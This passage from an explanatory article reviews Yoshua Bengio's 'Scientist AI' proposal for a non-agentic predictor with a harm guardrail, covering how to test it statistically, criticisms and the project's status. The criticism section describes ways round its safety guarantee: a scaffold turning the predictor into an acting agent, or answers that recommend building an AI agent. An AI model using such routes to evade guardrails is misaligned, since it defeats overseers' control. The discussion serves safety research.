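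Such tests can refute the case but can't prove it, as Bengio and colleagues say. If 300 independently trained predictors were all safe, that would show with 95% confidence that the dangerous fraction is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million predictors. R is even harder to measure, because it includes the fraction of dangerous predictors among untrained networks with low loss. Such networks are so rare that random sampling will never find one. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics to estimate rare states, and Langevin dynamics to explore a band.

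Testers would also need the exact posterior to decide whether a predictor was dangerous. They could start with small artificial worlds where the posterior can be computed exactly, like those Dalal and colleagues used, and add a rare hazard that appears in many questions. Training several hundred small networks on such a world would show whether they miss the hazard independently or all at once.

### Criticism from outside

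Some critics doubt that the distinction between predicting and acting means much. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic pointed out that a classifier that grades chess moves becomes a chess-playing agent once someone treats its outputs as moves. The 2026 paper partly accepts this, saying that a system built around the predictor may be an agent, and leaves the safety of such systems to later work. The consequence ban is more than a change of label because it restricts how the predictor came to give its answers. But it gives no assurance about a program that queries the predictor to find a plan that would work and then carries out the plan.

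*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a similar concern about the answers themselves. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might output steps that include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail could block this answer only if the system predicted what the agent might do and the developers' definition of harm covered it. The post also argues that actively seeking information is the better way to do science. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold run searches and use tools, but they haven't yet shown that this is as effective.

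*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* mentions another objection, a published critique based on the impossibility of causal inference without action. A predictor can learn from other people's experiments, so the critique doesn't rule out the design, but it is a real difficulty for questions about the predictor's own influence, which no past experiment has tested. The paper requires every future event to follow a causal mechanism that also operated in the past. Physical laws satisfy this requirement, but it is much harder to find a past counterpart for the way a society reacts to its first very accurate AI forecaster.

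### What exists so far

None of these publications reports measurements of a trained Scientist AI predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The method for handling self-fulfilling forecasts depends on evaluating counterfactual questions accurately, which they call an open problem. The 2026 paper proposes training the predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model. It claims, without testing this, that the predictor could match a language model's predictive ability with the same data and computing power.

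The paper's argument supports the claim that a predictor closer to the posterior is both more accurate and less likely to let through harm that the posterior can predict. LawZero went further when it announced the paper, saying that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but a stricter guardrail still withholds more useful answers. In September 2026, Lu and Bengio presented the Scientist AI more modestly, as one layer of protection alongside limits on permissions, independent checks, monitoring and human approval.

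Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can be made into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The theorem published in 2026 doesn't cover this extension to agents. Wiblin also reports that critics think the approach may be less sound in practice than in theory, and that AI is advancing so quickly, and at such cost, that the Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter.
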